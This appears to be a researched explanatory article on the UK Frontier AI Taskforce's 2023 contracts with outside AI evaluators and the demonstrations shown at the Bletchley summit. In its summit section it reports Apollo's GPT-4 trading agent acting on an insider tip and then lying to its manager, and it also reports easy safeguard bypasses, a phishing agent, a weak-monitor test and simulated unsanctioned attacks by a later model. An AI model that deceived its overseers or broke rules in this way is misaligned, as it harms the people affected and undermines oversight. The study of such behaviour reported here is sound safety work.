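# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce's 2023 partnerships with outside AI evaluators

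## The Taskforce, its eleven partners and the contracts

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence from June to November 2023. Its main job was to build a team of researchers who could test the most capable AI models for the government. It started with almost no such researchers, so it turned to outside organisations and by the end of October counted eleven of them as partners. In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under both names).

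A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Most of the evaluations that concerned the Taskforce were tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. A third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests a model it did not build, whether a government body, a company or a non-profit. Model access means whatever the developer lets a tester use, from the public product to unreleased versions or the model's internal workings.

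### Origins, money and staff

The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced £100 million of start-up funding in April 2023 for what was then the Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many uses.) In an answer that September, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, said the Taskforce's mission was to support the safe development and use of foundation models in the public and private sectors, and also to evaluate risks at the frontier.

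Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, became chair in June. He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, an unusually direct reporting line for an outsider. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" but also explained that it followed ordinary government spending rules. DSIT's most senior civil servant answered for the spending, Treasury controls applied, and ministers were accountable to Parliament. Because of these rules, some of its deals with partners appear on public registers.

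The same report announced the unit's new name, Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth argued that the unit was needed because evaluations had to come from a neutral third party, or AI companies would be marking their own homework.

When Hogarth arrived, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 by early September and 150 by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report. This measure is generous, because one senior academic raises the total a lot, and Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford while he served. Headcount is a clearer measure. An undated ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes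 parliamentary records, gives the Taskforce's size as 14 researchers. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported over 30 technical researchers nearly a year after Hogarth's arrival.

The Taskforce's research group of fourteen people was small for the range of subjects it had to cover, which included computer security, biology, social harms and the behaviour of deceptive models. The government had also set itself a deadline, the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

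### Three rounds of partners

Hogarth named the first partners in the September report. ARC Evals, a non-profit that took the name METR in December 2023, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. This is roughly the ability to keep running and acquire resources without human help. ARC Evals was to work with the Taskforce on risks "just beyond the frontier" in the weeks before the summit. Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity firm, would study the overlap between frontier AI and computer security under Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology, would lend its two founders to help design evaluations of social effects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research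 non-profit, would help the Taskforce work with the wider scientific community, along with his team.

According to the paragraph on ARC Evals, the Taskforce would also be "engaging with" Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and with Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team at RAND, the American policy research organisation.

In mid-October, the government announced a second round of partnerships, with "new contracts" for Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. The announcement appears in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The three were to study how far AI systems improve people's abilities in specialised fields, and how well current safeguards make models refuse or block harmful requests. Advai, a British company that had grown through defence contracts, was to look for the limits and vulnerabilities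 of large language models, according to Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, covered the life sciences. The government said little about the role of Faculty, a London AI company, beyond the joint description.

The last two partners joined on 30 October, two days before the summit. Apollo Research, then five months old, tested models for deception and was helping the Taskforce understand how humans might lose control of AI systems. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source software for sharing data and models under controls, was to supply infrastructure for governments and research organisations to do safety research together.

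The total is eleven only if it includes RAND and Redwood. In September the Taskforce was "engaging with" them, and by the end of October it listed them among its partnerships. It is unclear from the reports whether anything had changed in between. The Taskforce also had personal ties to some of the partners. Paul Christiano, who sat on its advisory board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, and its staff included people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

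### What the Taskforce paid for

The government publishes its contracts on two websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, which is mainly for larger purchases. Together they list six contracts during the Taskforce's lifetime with four of the eleven partners.

Trail of Bits started first, under a contract that began on 24 July, more than six weeks before Hogarth announced the partnership (Contracts Finder, 2023). It then had a two-week contract in early September (Contracts Finder) and a six-week contract that ended two days before the summit (Contracts Finder). Faculty's contract began on 5 September, two days before a progress report that did not mention the company. Its entry in Contracts Finder indicates the contract's purpose only through a link to the summit's web page. The department awarded contracts to Advai and Gryphon on 21 September. Contracts Finder (Advai) and Contracts Finder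 (Gryphon) both list an end date of 20 November, well after the summit.

| Partner | Dates in 2023 | Value | Stated purpose | Procedure recorded in Contracts Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July to 21 August | £164,700 | Structured evaluations of cyber capabilities | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | 4 to 18 September | £88,000 | Same wording | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September to 30 October | £406,100 | Same wording | Framework call-off |
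| Faculty | 5 September to 3 November | £487,325 | AI safety research linked to a "unique capability" | Direct award |
| Advai | 25 September to 20 November | £122,870 | AI safety research on a "unique capability" | Direct award |
| Gryphon Scientific | 21 September to 20 November | £52,776 | Potential of language models to speed up the life sciences | Direct award |
| Total | | £1,321,771 | | |

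Half of the £1.32 million went to Trail of Bits and more than a third to Faculty. Gryphon, the only biology specialist among the four, got 4%, but AISI gave it a much larger contract in January 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

The recorded contracts total about 1.3% of the £100 million, which was start-up funding for the whole Taskforce, including staff, and was never a budget for partners. The total leaves out any payments made through routes the registers do not cover. The contracts were small and short, none longer than nine weeks, and most of the Taskforce's money went elsewhere or was left for later.

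The stated purposes give little detail. Gryphon's reads like a study of scientific productivity, although the Taskforce presented its network as expert in biosecurity risk. Someone who read the notice without the October announcement would probably not guess that it had to do with safety. But a model that helps a well-meaning biologist work faster may also help someone with worse intentions, so a test of the first gives some evidence about the second.

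### How a direct award works

A government department buying goods or services usually advertises the work, invites bids, scores them and picks a winner. In a direct award, it chooses a supplier without inviting competing bids, agrees terms with that supplier and publishes a notice afterwards. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, then in force, allowed direct awards only on listed grounds.

The department wrote in Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) that there was no competition for the Faculty contract because the services "can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons". It used the same sentence, with the name changed, in Find Tender's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), which covers the £406,100 contract with Trail of Bits. Both notices list price as the award criterion, but each records only one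 tender, so price can have had little influence on the award.

The regulation also requires that there be no reasonable alternative and that the buyer did not create the lack of competition by drawing the requirement too narrowly. An outsider cannot tell from the notices whether these conditions were met. The department referred to a "unique capability" for Trail of Bits, Faculty and Advai, but did not say what the capability was in any of the three cases.

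The claim is believable for Trail of Bits, since few firms in mid-2023 had tested language models for cyber risk and Khlaaf had done closely related work at OpenAI. For Faculty and Advai, the phrase is the only justification that is public. Time probably mattered too, because a full competition begun in September was unlikely to deliver results by 1 November. The regulations had a separate ground for extreme urgency, but it covered only events that the buyer could not have foreseen, and a summit called by the government itself would have fit that description poorly.

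### One contract on two registers

The records of the £406,100 contract with Trail of Bits are inconsistent. On Contracts Finder, the department listed it as a call-off from a framework, a standing agreement that fixes terms in advance. Departments order, or "call off", particular jobs under a framework, either after a small competition among the suppliers or directly from one of them. On Find a Tender, the department recorded the same contract as an award without competition. It also ticked a box to say that the purchase fell outside the procurement regulations, but justified the award under regulation 32 of those regulations, an exemption it would not have needed if the regulations did not apply.

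A redacted copy of the paperwork suggests how this came about. It is DSIT's *Framework Award Form*, a standard government template for setting up a framework. The parties are DSIT and Trail of Bits, the "framework" starts on 18 September and expires on 30 October, and the order procedure is "Direct award (under framework terms)". The agreement has one supplier and lasts exactly as long as one job, so it does not function as a framework. Most likely officials used the template for a one-off purchase and the label carried over into Contracts Finder. If so, Find a Tender describes this contract better. The paperwork does not show whether the two earlier Trail of Bits contracts worked the same way.

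The form is also a fair sample of what the public can and cannot see. Its visible parts include:

- the title of the work, with the tag "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", which implies earlier phases
- the dates, and an option to extend by up to four weeks
- the signing date, 14 September, and the fact that someone signed for the Taskforce

The department removed the prices under section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects commercial interests, and the signatories' names and job titles under section 40, which protects personal data. Both registers list the total price, so the price redaction mainly hides how many people worked on the contract, for how many days, and at what rate. The weekly cost rose from about £41,000 in the first Trail of Bits contract to nearly £68,000 in the third, but without those details readers can't tell whether the increase came from a larger team or higher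 rates.

The larger gap is that the form leaves the specification of the work to a separate schedule and does not mention which models Trail of Bits would test, what access it would have, or who could publish the results. The title, "Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security", sounds like a policy study, while the short description in the notice refers to evaluations.

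### Partners without a public contract

No notice of a Taskforce contract has been found for the other seven partners, and the terms of their work are not public. Their ties to the Taskforce also took different forms. A paid contract normally gives the government a defined piece of work by a set date. Under a secondment, a person works temporarily inside the host organisation while still employed by their own. Informal cooperation may involve regular conversations or substantial shared research, but neither side is obliged to deliver a result.

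Only the Collective Intelligence Project's partnership was clearly a secondment. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were to join the Taskforce, but neither progress report says who paid them. The Taskforce wrote only that it was working or engaging with ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. METR, formerly ARC Evals, says it is funded by donations and lists AISI as a partner, but this doesn't establish its arrangement with the Taskforce in 2023.

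RAND is a little harder to classify. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* shows that the department bought something from Rand Europe, the organisation's Cambridge arm. But the buyer on the form is DSIT as a whole, and the supplier is not the American team that Hogarth named, so the form does not prove that the Taskforce paid for that team's help.

In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported that AISI had contracted it to build deception evaluations, and that it had held two commercial contracts in all and received funding from seven philanthropic sources. Apollo also described the demonstration it made for the summit but did not say whether anyone had paid for it. OpenMined announced its partnership as "strategic" and did not mention money.

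A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) states that central government contracts above £12,000 from this period are on Contracts Finder. If departments published all such contracts, the seven partners without a notice had no contract above that amount with the Taskforce. They could still have had grants, which are not procurement contracts, or secondments, which need not be. The register may well also have gaps, since officials filed one purchase on it under two procedures. Most of the seven probably worked without the kind of contract Trail of Bits had, but this is a guess for any one of them.

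## What the partners tested before the Bletchley summit, and what they found

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, the Taskforce's researchers were due to give ten-minute demonstrations on four areas of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave the fullest public account of the work behind these demonstrations in February 2024, when it described its approach to evaluations. It credited work to five of the eleven partners: Trail of Bits, Faculty, ARC Evals, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. RAND and Gryphon Scientific spent part of the same year on a study of biological attack planning, which RAND published. No test results from the other four partners' work with the Taskforce appear to be public.

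### What a demonstration can show

Two days before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce predicted "the most compelling and nuanced presentations" of frontier AI risk that any government had given. The AI Safety Institute later described a more modest purpose, which was to show policymakers, academics, campaigners and companies what current models could do and what the next ones might do, "not to present robust evaluations research". Partners did some of the work on their own and some with the Taskforce, and government staff did the rest.

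A demonstration is a staged example that shows a behaviour is possible. One recorded case of a current model deceiving its user without being told to is enough to show that this can happen, however long the researchers looked for it. It does not show how often models deceive people, because the team may have tried fifty scenarios and presented only the one that worked. A failed demonstration is also weak evidence that a model is incapable of a behaviour, because the same model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

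To measure an ability, testers need to choose the tasks beforehand, run each one many times and compare the results with a baseline, such as an older model or people working without a model. The results still apply only to what they tested. AISI wrote that its evaluations were preliminary and that it did not aim to declare any system "safe".

### Cyber-attacks and safeguards

Trail of Bits did the work closest to an evaluation. Its security specialists split a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of a system. They scored language models against experts on each task. The AI Safety Institute concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which the models available then could make a novice more capable or faster.

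That finding is cautious, and the design could not have supported a much bolder one, because the scores rested on experts' judgement and nobody measured how people did without a model. A model that does half as well as a specialist at some task adds nothing for a novice who could do equally well with a search engine, but it adds a lot for a novice who would make no progress that way. The Trail of Bits scores cannot distinguish these cases. Under AISI's definition, a test of uplift (the extra ability a person gains from using a model) must include a comparison with existing tools such as web search.

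AISI later commissioned a study that included this comparison, but in biology. The contract notice, Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies*, describes research into whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. A copy on a tender-tracking website, Intelapp's *Human Uplift Studies*, describes a randomised trial in which people attempt a laboratory task with help from internet search, a language model or a human expert.

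AISI illustrated its cyber work with a model that invented a convincing social media persona for a simulated network, and noted that someone could produce thousands of them with little effort. This example has more to do with disinformation than with breaking into computers. It also shows only that the model can do the task, not whether attackers would want it to. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that many cyber tests have this problem, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much damage they would do with it. They point out that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, although models could already write good phishing emails.

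Faculty worked with the Taskforce to test models' safeguards. Users needed little skill to overcome them. The simplest attempts worked immediately, and more elaborate ones took a couple of hours. Some harmful requests did not trigger the safeguards at all. AISI published no success rate and did not say which models or how many requests Faculty tried, so the result can't serve as a benchmark for later models. But even a few successes this quick and easy are strong evidence that the safeguards would not stop a determined person.

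AISI also compared how much models and web search help users with harmful tasks. In many cases both gave broadly the same information, though models were sometimes faster. For some uses, models could also coach users and help them fix mistakes, which a search engine does not do. But the models were often wrong, so they might leave a novice worse off. AISI did not name a partner for this work or describe the test, so the finding is hard to assess.

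### An agent that could not finish its scam

The Taskforce used work by ARC Evals, some of it unpublished, for the session on loss of control. ARC Evals tested an AI agent, which is a model that can plan and take actions with tools such as a web browser. ARC Evals gave the agent a single instruction, to obtain the login details of a university student who had volunteered for the test, and let it work with minimal human intervention.

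The agent made its own plan. In one instance it researched the student accurately and drafted a tailored email, but failed to complete the practical steps, including setting up an account to send it from and building a fake university website. The AI Safety Institute concluded that models could act as agents but were not yet fully autonomous, because they regularly got stuck and did not do the work well enough to fool people.

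The agent managed the research and writing but had trouble with the infrastructure. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's suggestion that writing the email is probably not what limits phishing operations, since attacks fell sharply after a provider of free domain names shut down. But one task with one target is little evidence of how often an agent would get that far, and a somewhat better model might get past the practical steps.

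### Apollo's trading agent

Apollo Research produced the demonstration that drew the most detailed coverage. Apollo placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a text simulation of an investment company. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was called WhiteStone Inc. and the bot Alpha. The model had to run a share portfolio and report to a manager. It could make trades, send emails and write its reasoning in a private notepad. No real money or company was involved.

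BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* sets out the scenario step by step:

1. Employees told the bot that the company was struggling and needed good results.
2. They passed on a tip that another company expected a merger, which would raise its share price. They also said that trading on such information was illegal, and the bot acknowledged that it should not use the tip.
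3. Another message suggested that the company was in financial trouble.
4. The bot reasoned that doing nothing looked like a bigger risk than insider trading, and it bought the shares.
5. When asked whether it had used inside information, it said no.

The AI Safety Institute reported that the agent acted on the tip about 70% of the time. The agent then "frequently" lied when its manager asked about the tip, though the institute gave no figure for this. In its notepad, the agent had reasoned that it was better not to admit to insider trading. If the notepad accurately records how the agent reached its answer, the denial was deliberate.

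Nobody had told the model to break the law or to lie. The lie is more worrying for anyone supervising AI agents, because a manager who relied on the agent's own reports would not have learned of the trade.

Apollo Research also tested GPT-4 under different degrees of pressure, and reported in *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the behaviour was consistent. It added that the model "doubles down" when someone asks directly about the trade. But all the variations used the same story about one trader, so we can infer much less from them about how GPT-4 would behave in a different job.

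Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, qualified this finding, telling the BBC that the team "had to look for it a little bit" and that in most situations models would not act this way. He also said the behaviour was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and was "more of an accident". But Apollo used "strategic deception" in the title of its own page and called the behaviour consistent there. Most likely, GPT-4 behaved consistently within this scenario but did not pursue deception across different ones.

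The 70% rate comes from a situation that Apollo built to bring the behaviour out. It is not an estimate of how often trading bots would break the law, and AISI warned that the work was "a demo of a single example". Apollo's larger worry was that more capable models could deceive their overseers and escape human control. That worry assumes the tendency will persist as models improve. Hobbhahn thought the step from GPT-4 to models whose deception would matter was not that big. He suggested that the tendency might persist because developers find it much easier to train a model to be helpful than to be honest.

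Redwood Research contributed a small experiment in which a weaker model checked a stronger one's work and often missed deliberate flaws in it.

### The government's own tests

Some of the results in the same account came from government staff, not the partners. The best known comes from a set of 101 microbiology questions that the in-house team gave to models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%, and the scores are comparable because the questions stayed the same. The AI Safety Institute gave no score for human experts, so it is unclear whether 60% is impressive. Answering questions is also quite different from doing laboratory work.

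The in-house team also tested for social bias. It described teenagers to a language model and asked for career advice, changing only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74% of the time. This test was better controlled than most of the partners' work because only one fact differed between the two cases, but AISI published the numbers for just this one profile. In a second test, staff repeated an academic study of image models and found that newer models still produced stereotyped pictures.

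### RAND and Gryphon's study of biological attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on models from summer 2023. It cites chat records from August and September, but the final results came too late for the summit. RAND announced them on 25 January 2024 in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*

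Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups and planned a biological attack on paper. In each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts then scored every plan from 1 to 9, with four judging biological feasibility and four judging operational feasibility.

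The main measure, "viability", was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 and 3 gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 64% of the time if models made no difference. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the abilities of models at the time.

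The numbers alone are too weak to support that conclusion. Only four teams worked without a model, and the study could detect a difference of about one point on the scale but not a much smaller one. It could easily have missed modest help from a model. The researchers also found no critical information in the chat records that gave the teams a meaningful advantage. That makes the conclusion more believable, at least for these two models and these users.

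The people on a team seemed to matter more than the tools. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison. Two had little background in biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen, even though they had access to a model. The third team, whose members were very experienced with language models, got the highest score, mainly by reading the scientific literature. But fewer experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

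Safeguards also complicate the result. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to the internet. Users of the other got round its safeguards more easily but had to spend time checking its answers. So for the first model at least, the experiment measured the model and its safeguards together. Faculty found that safeguards could be bypassed quickly, which suggests that more skilled or persistent users might have got more help from the first model, although nobody outside the two projects knows whether they used the same models.

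In December 2023, before the final report, Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side significantly better than teams without one, with no significant difference on the science. In the final report, teams with a model scored 3.38 on the operational side and teams without one scored 3.06, which was not a significant difference. Neither document gives a reason for the change. The final report is the better guide because it includes the scores and the tests, and Casagrande had called his version preliminary.

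RAND and Gryphon, both partners of the Taskforce, appear to have done this study together but not on the Taskforce's behalf. Gryphon helped to design the study and supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges. RAND paid for it from gifts and its own income. Hogarth's September report named Mouton among the RAND researchers he was engaging with, but the study's only mention of the Taskforce is an endnote that cites that report.

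Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, a listing of the company's public contracts, includes a small government contract whose title begins with "AI Taskforce", which ties it directly to the unit. No findings from that contract appear to be public. Casagrande's statement covers other work, chiefly for the AI company Anthropic, and does not mention the Taskforce.

For Anthropic, Gryphon had asked models several dozen questions about biological weapons, each at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable they were, but he accepted that the exercise could not show whether this knowledge would be enough for an attacker, or whether a model was a better source than a search engine.

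### How far the models have moved since

All of these results are for models from 2023 or earlier, and the abilities tested have improved a lot since then. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of the institute's own testing.

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% on average (2025) |
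| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% completed (early 2023) | Over 60% for the two best models (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | About 60% above them (2025) |

These tests show that the practical failures that stopped the phishing agent were a poor guide to what later agents could do. They did not repeat the summit work, so they don't show what Apollo's trader or ARC Evals' agent would do with a newer model. In 2025, models still struggled with long attacks in simulated networks, where they had to succeed at several stages in a row.

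Models' cyber abilities have since grown faster. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did significantly better than the new trend.

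AISI now has a biology study with the kind of comparison that the Trail of Bits work lacked. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a difficult laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. This is clear evidence of uplift, but the task is much narrower than planning an attack, so the finding does not overturn RAND's result for 2023. RAND's own publications have since moved towards finding uplift. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users.

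Some safeguards have improved. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Protections were much weaker on other models and for other kinds of request, and AISI's testers had found a way through the safeguards of every system they tried.

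Models have continued to take unauthorised actions in simulations, the behaviour Apollo demonstrated. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their victims through software the victims depend on.

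## Three views of how a state should get its testing done

People have disagreed since 2023 about whether a government should get its testing done the way the Taskforce did. The Taskforce hired researchers and brought in outside specialists at once. Apollo Research, and later a group of academics and evaluators, wanted independent evaluators to be a permanent part of the system, with government funding them, setting standards and helping them get access to models. Critics thought the Taskforce had drawn on too narrow a group and relied too heavily on the companies it was supposed to check.

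### Hire and buy at once

Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 that the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity" (*Large language models*, transcript, 2023). He argued that when Britain worked out its rules on fertility treatment, it could draw on deep expertise in universities and the public sector. In AI, he said, leading researchers had left universities for companies with far more money and computing power, and those companies had ended up assessing their own models. He accepted that OpenAI had made an "earnest effort" to assess GPT-4 before release, but he thought self-assessment untenable for such a consequential technology.

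The rest of his argument was about the shortage of researchers and time. The Taskforce then had ten researchers with frontier experience, companies were offering such people ten times the government's pay, and the summit was seven weeks away. Hogarth planned to spend mainly on recruitment, so the short contracts with specialist firms probably covered subjects that the new team could not yet handle. He also wanted to bring AI researchers together with national security officials, who already knew a lot about cyber and biological attacks.

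Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given a different reason for starting early. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark (2023) warned that July that evaluation was hard and poorly understood, but said that a taskforce that attempted it would produce better evidence about how far it could work. That is a good argument for trying, though it also implies that nobody should put much weight on the first results. The argument also came from a company whose models the Taskforce hoped to test.

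Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, objected at the same hearing that Britain already had the people. He was "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, since he had worked with it for seven years. The government had also just announced £30 million for a research hub on responsible AI, which had received little attention. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, in effect gave the best reply. She said that most cutting-edge work now happened in industrial laboratories with budgets the public sector could not match, so the government could not do what it had always done.

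Both have a point. British universities had plenty of people who understood machine learning, but very few people anywhere had tested a frontier model before its release, as ARC Evals had. Innes's reply works less well for harms to society, where hands-on experience with unreleased models matters less. Baroness Harding, a committee member, pointed out to Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she doubted that a "single-discipline" team could build good safeguards. Hogarth answered that the security risks were urgent and should come first, that a new organisation that tries to do everything does nothing, and that other work would go on in parallel. His plan for social evaluations with the Collective Intelligence Project is some evidence that he meant it.

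### Independent evaluators as a lasting layer

Apollo Research published its advice to the Taskforce on 11 October 2023, nineteen days before the Taskforce named it as a partner. Apollo Research's *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) started from the observation that companies look to government for technical standards, while government often lacks the knowledge to write them. The Taskforce had both technical staff and official backing, so Apollo wanted it to grow into a regulator in five steps:

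1. It would act as a hub, coordinating evaluators in Britain and advising other governments.
2. It would pay outsiders, through grants for open-ended research and contracts for narrower questions. Academics, non-profits and companies could all apply.
3. It would issue technical advice, and the government would have a legal duty to respond, as it does to its climate advisers under the Climate Change Act 2008.
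4. It would review and inspect frontier models, beginning with subjects that need state backing, such as biosecurity.
5. It would license AI developers, if Parliament ever required licences.

Apollo also wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on national security and on failures that could spread through whole systems, such as energy or communications. It suggested creating a confidential process to stop the publication of dangerous information, and planning with the intelligence agencies for incidents such as the illegal spread of a model.

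Under Apollo's plan, independent evaluators would do much of the research, but the state would have strong powers. The Taskforce would decide what to fund and might eventually decide who could build frontier models. Apollo had an interest in the plan because it would have been eligible for the grants it proposed. The case for those grants still has to be judged on its merits, and later work by a wider group supports a good part of it.

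*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to develop an evaluation. Developing here means designing the test, though someone else may run it and interpret the results. One author worked at Apollo and another at AISI, both among the organisations concerned.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | Needs a lot of resources, does little to build up other evaluators |
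| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified information | Needs a lot of resources, takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Room to experiment, replication by others, more evaluators | Less quality control and public accountability |
| AI companies | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

One suggestion is that a state should first ask who can develop a given test, and then which of those developers would be fastest and independent enough. If a capable developer's interests differ from the public's, the state should also ask whether a public body could tell if the test was bad.

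Thurnherr and colleagues think that who should develop a test depends on its subject. They would have government institutes develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because such tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. For uplift studies that use unclassified biology, and for cyber tests that need only ordinary access, they would fund several third parties, and perhaps also make companies develop tests that others can verify. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the UK government, claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security, but many of these evaluations do not need the state, though some clearly do. By this standard, the Taskforce was right to use outside evaluators for cyber and biology, though it hired one firm for each where Thurnherr and colleagues would want several.

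They argue for a permanent layer partly because it would make testing more resilient. Public budgets get cut, and a government institute that did all the testing could become a "single point of failure". In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine evaluation regimes in other industries to consider whether the state should test, support private evaluators or do both. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, the comparison showed that public bodies, or private ones they appoint, tend to do more of the testing and judging where risks are high and information is sensitive, but too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

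The main difficulty for the second view is that evaluators need income. If the income comes from AI companies, an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could fund evaluators, accredit them and negotiate with companies on their behalf. That would make evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on government. It would also require officials who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one, so the second view still requires some of the in-house hiring that Hogarth wanted.

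### The critics

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, made the harshest criticism of the people around the Taskforce on the eve of the summit. Its investigation appeared in Byline Times as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) and at greater length in its own *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023). Politico had raised related concerns in a September article that Byline Times cited.

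The Citizens claimed that technology companies and the effective altruism movement had influence over the Taskforce. Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice chair, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, a board member, ran a research institute that had received $10 million from Google since 2016. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, and its funders have put a lot of money into research on AI catastrophe. David Krueger, who helped the Taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from them. The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen researchers "with a different outlook", and argued that talk of distant catastrophe suits large companies because it draws attention away from harms they cause now.

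These links show who knew and funded whom, but not that anyone on the Taskforce changed a decision to suit a funder. The Citizens offered no example of that. Byline Times also remarked that effective altruist money was widespread in research on frontier risks. If so, almost any team of specialists would have had such ties, so having them is weaker grounds for suspecting any one person. But such common ties strengthen the worry about a shared outlook, because people with the same background may overlook the same things.

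DSIT did not answer The Citizens' request for comment. The closest things to a reply are Hogarth's answer to Baroness Harding and the make-up of the board, which included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a practising family doctor. The Citizens also asked whether public money was being used for private benefit, and the direct awards to Faculty and Advai leave room for suspicion. The Frontier AI Taskforce had invited other organisations to get in touch if they could help. Such an invitation widens the pool slightly but does not replace a competition, because it sets no criteria and nobody has to explain why an applicant lost.

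A House of Lords committee (2024) made a more careful version of the charge. It warned that officials without technical knowledge may come to rely on a "narrow pool of private sector expertise", which could produce rules that favour a few companies. It thought groupthink could have the same effect. It recommended structured challenge and outside criticism, including when departments decide whom to ask for advice.

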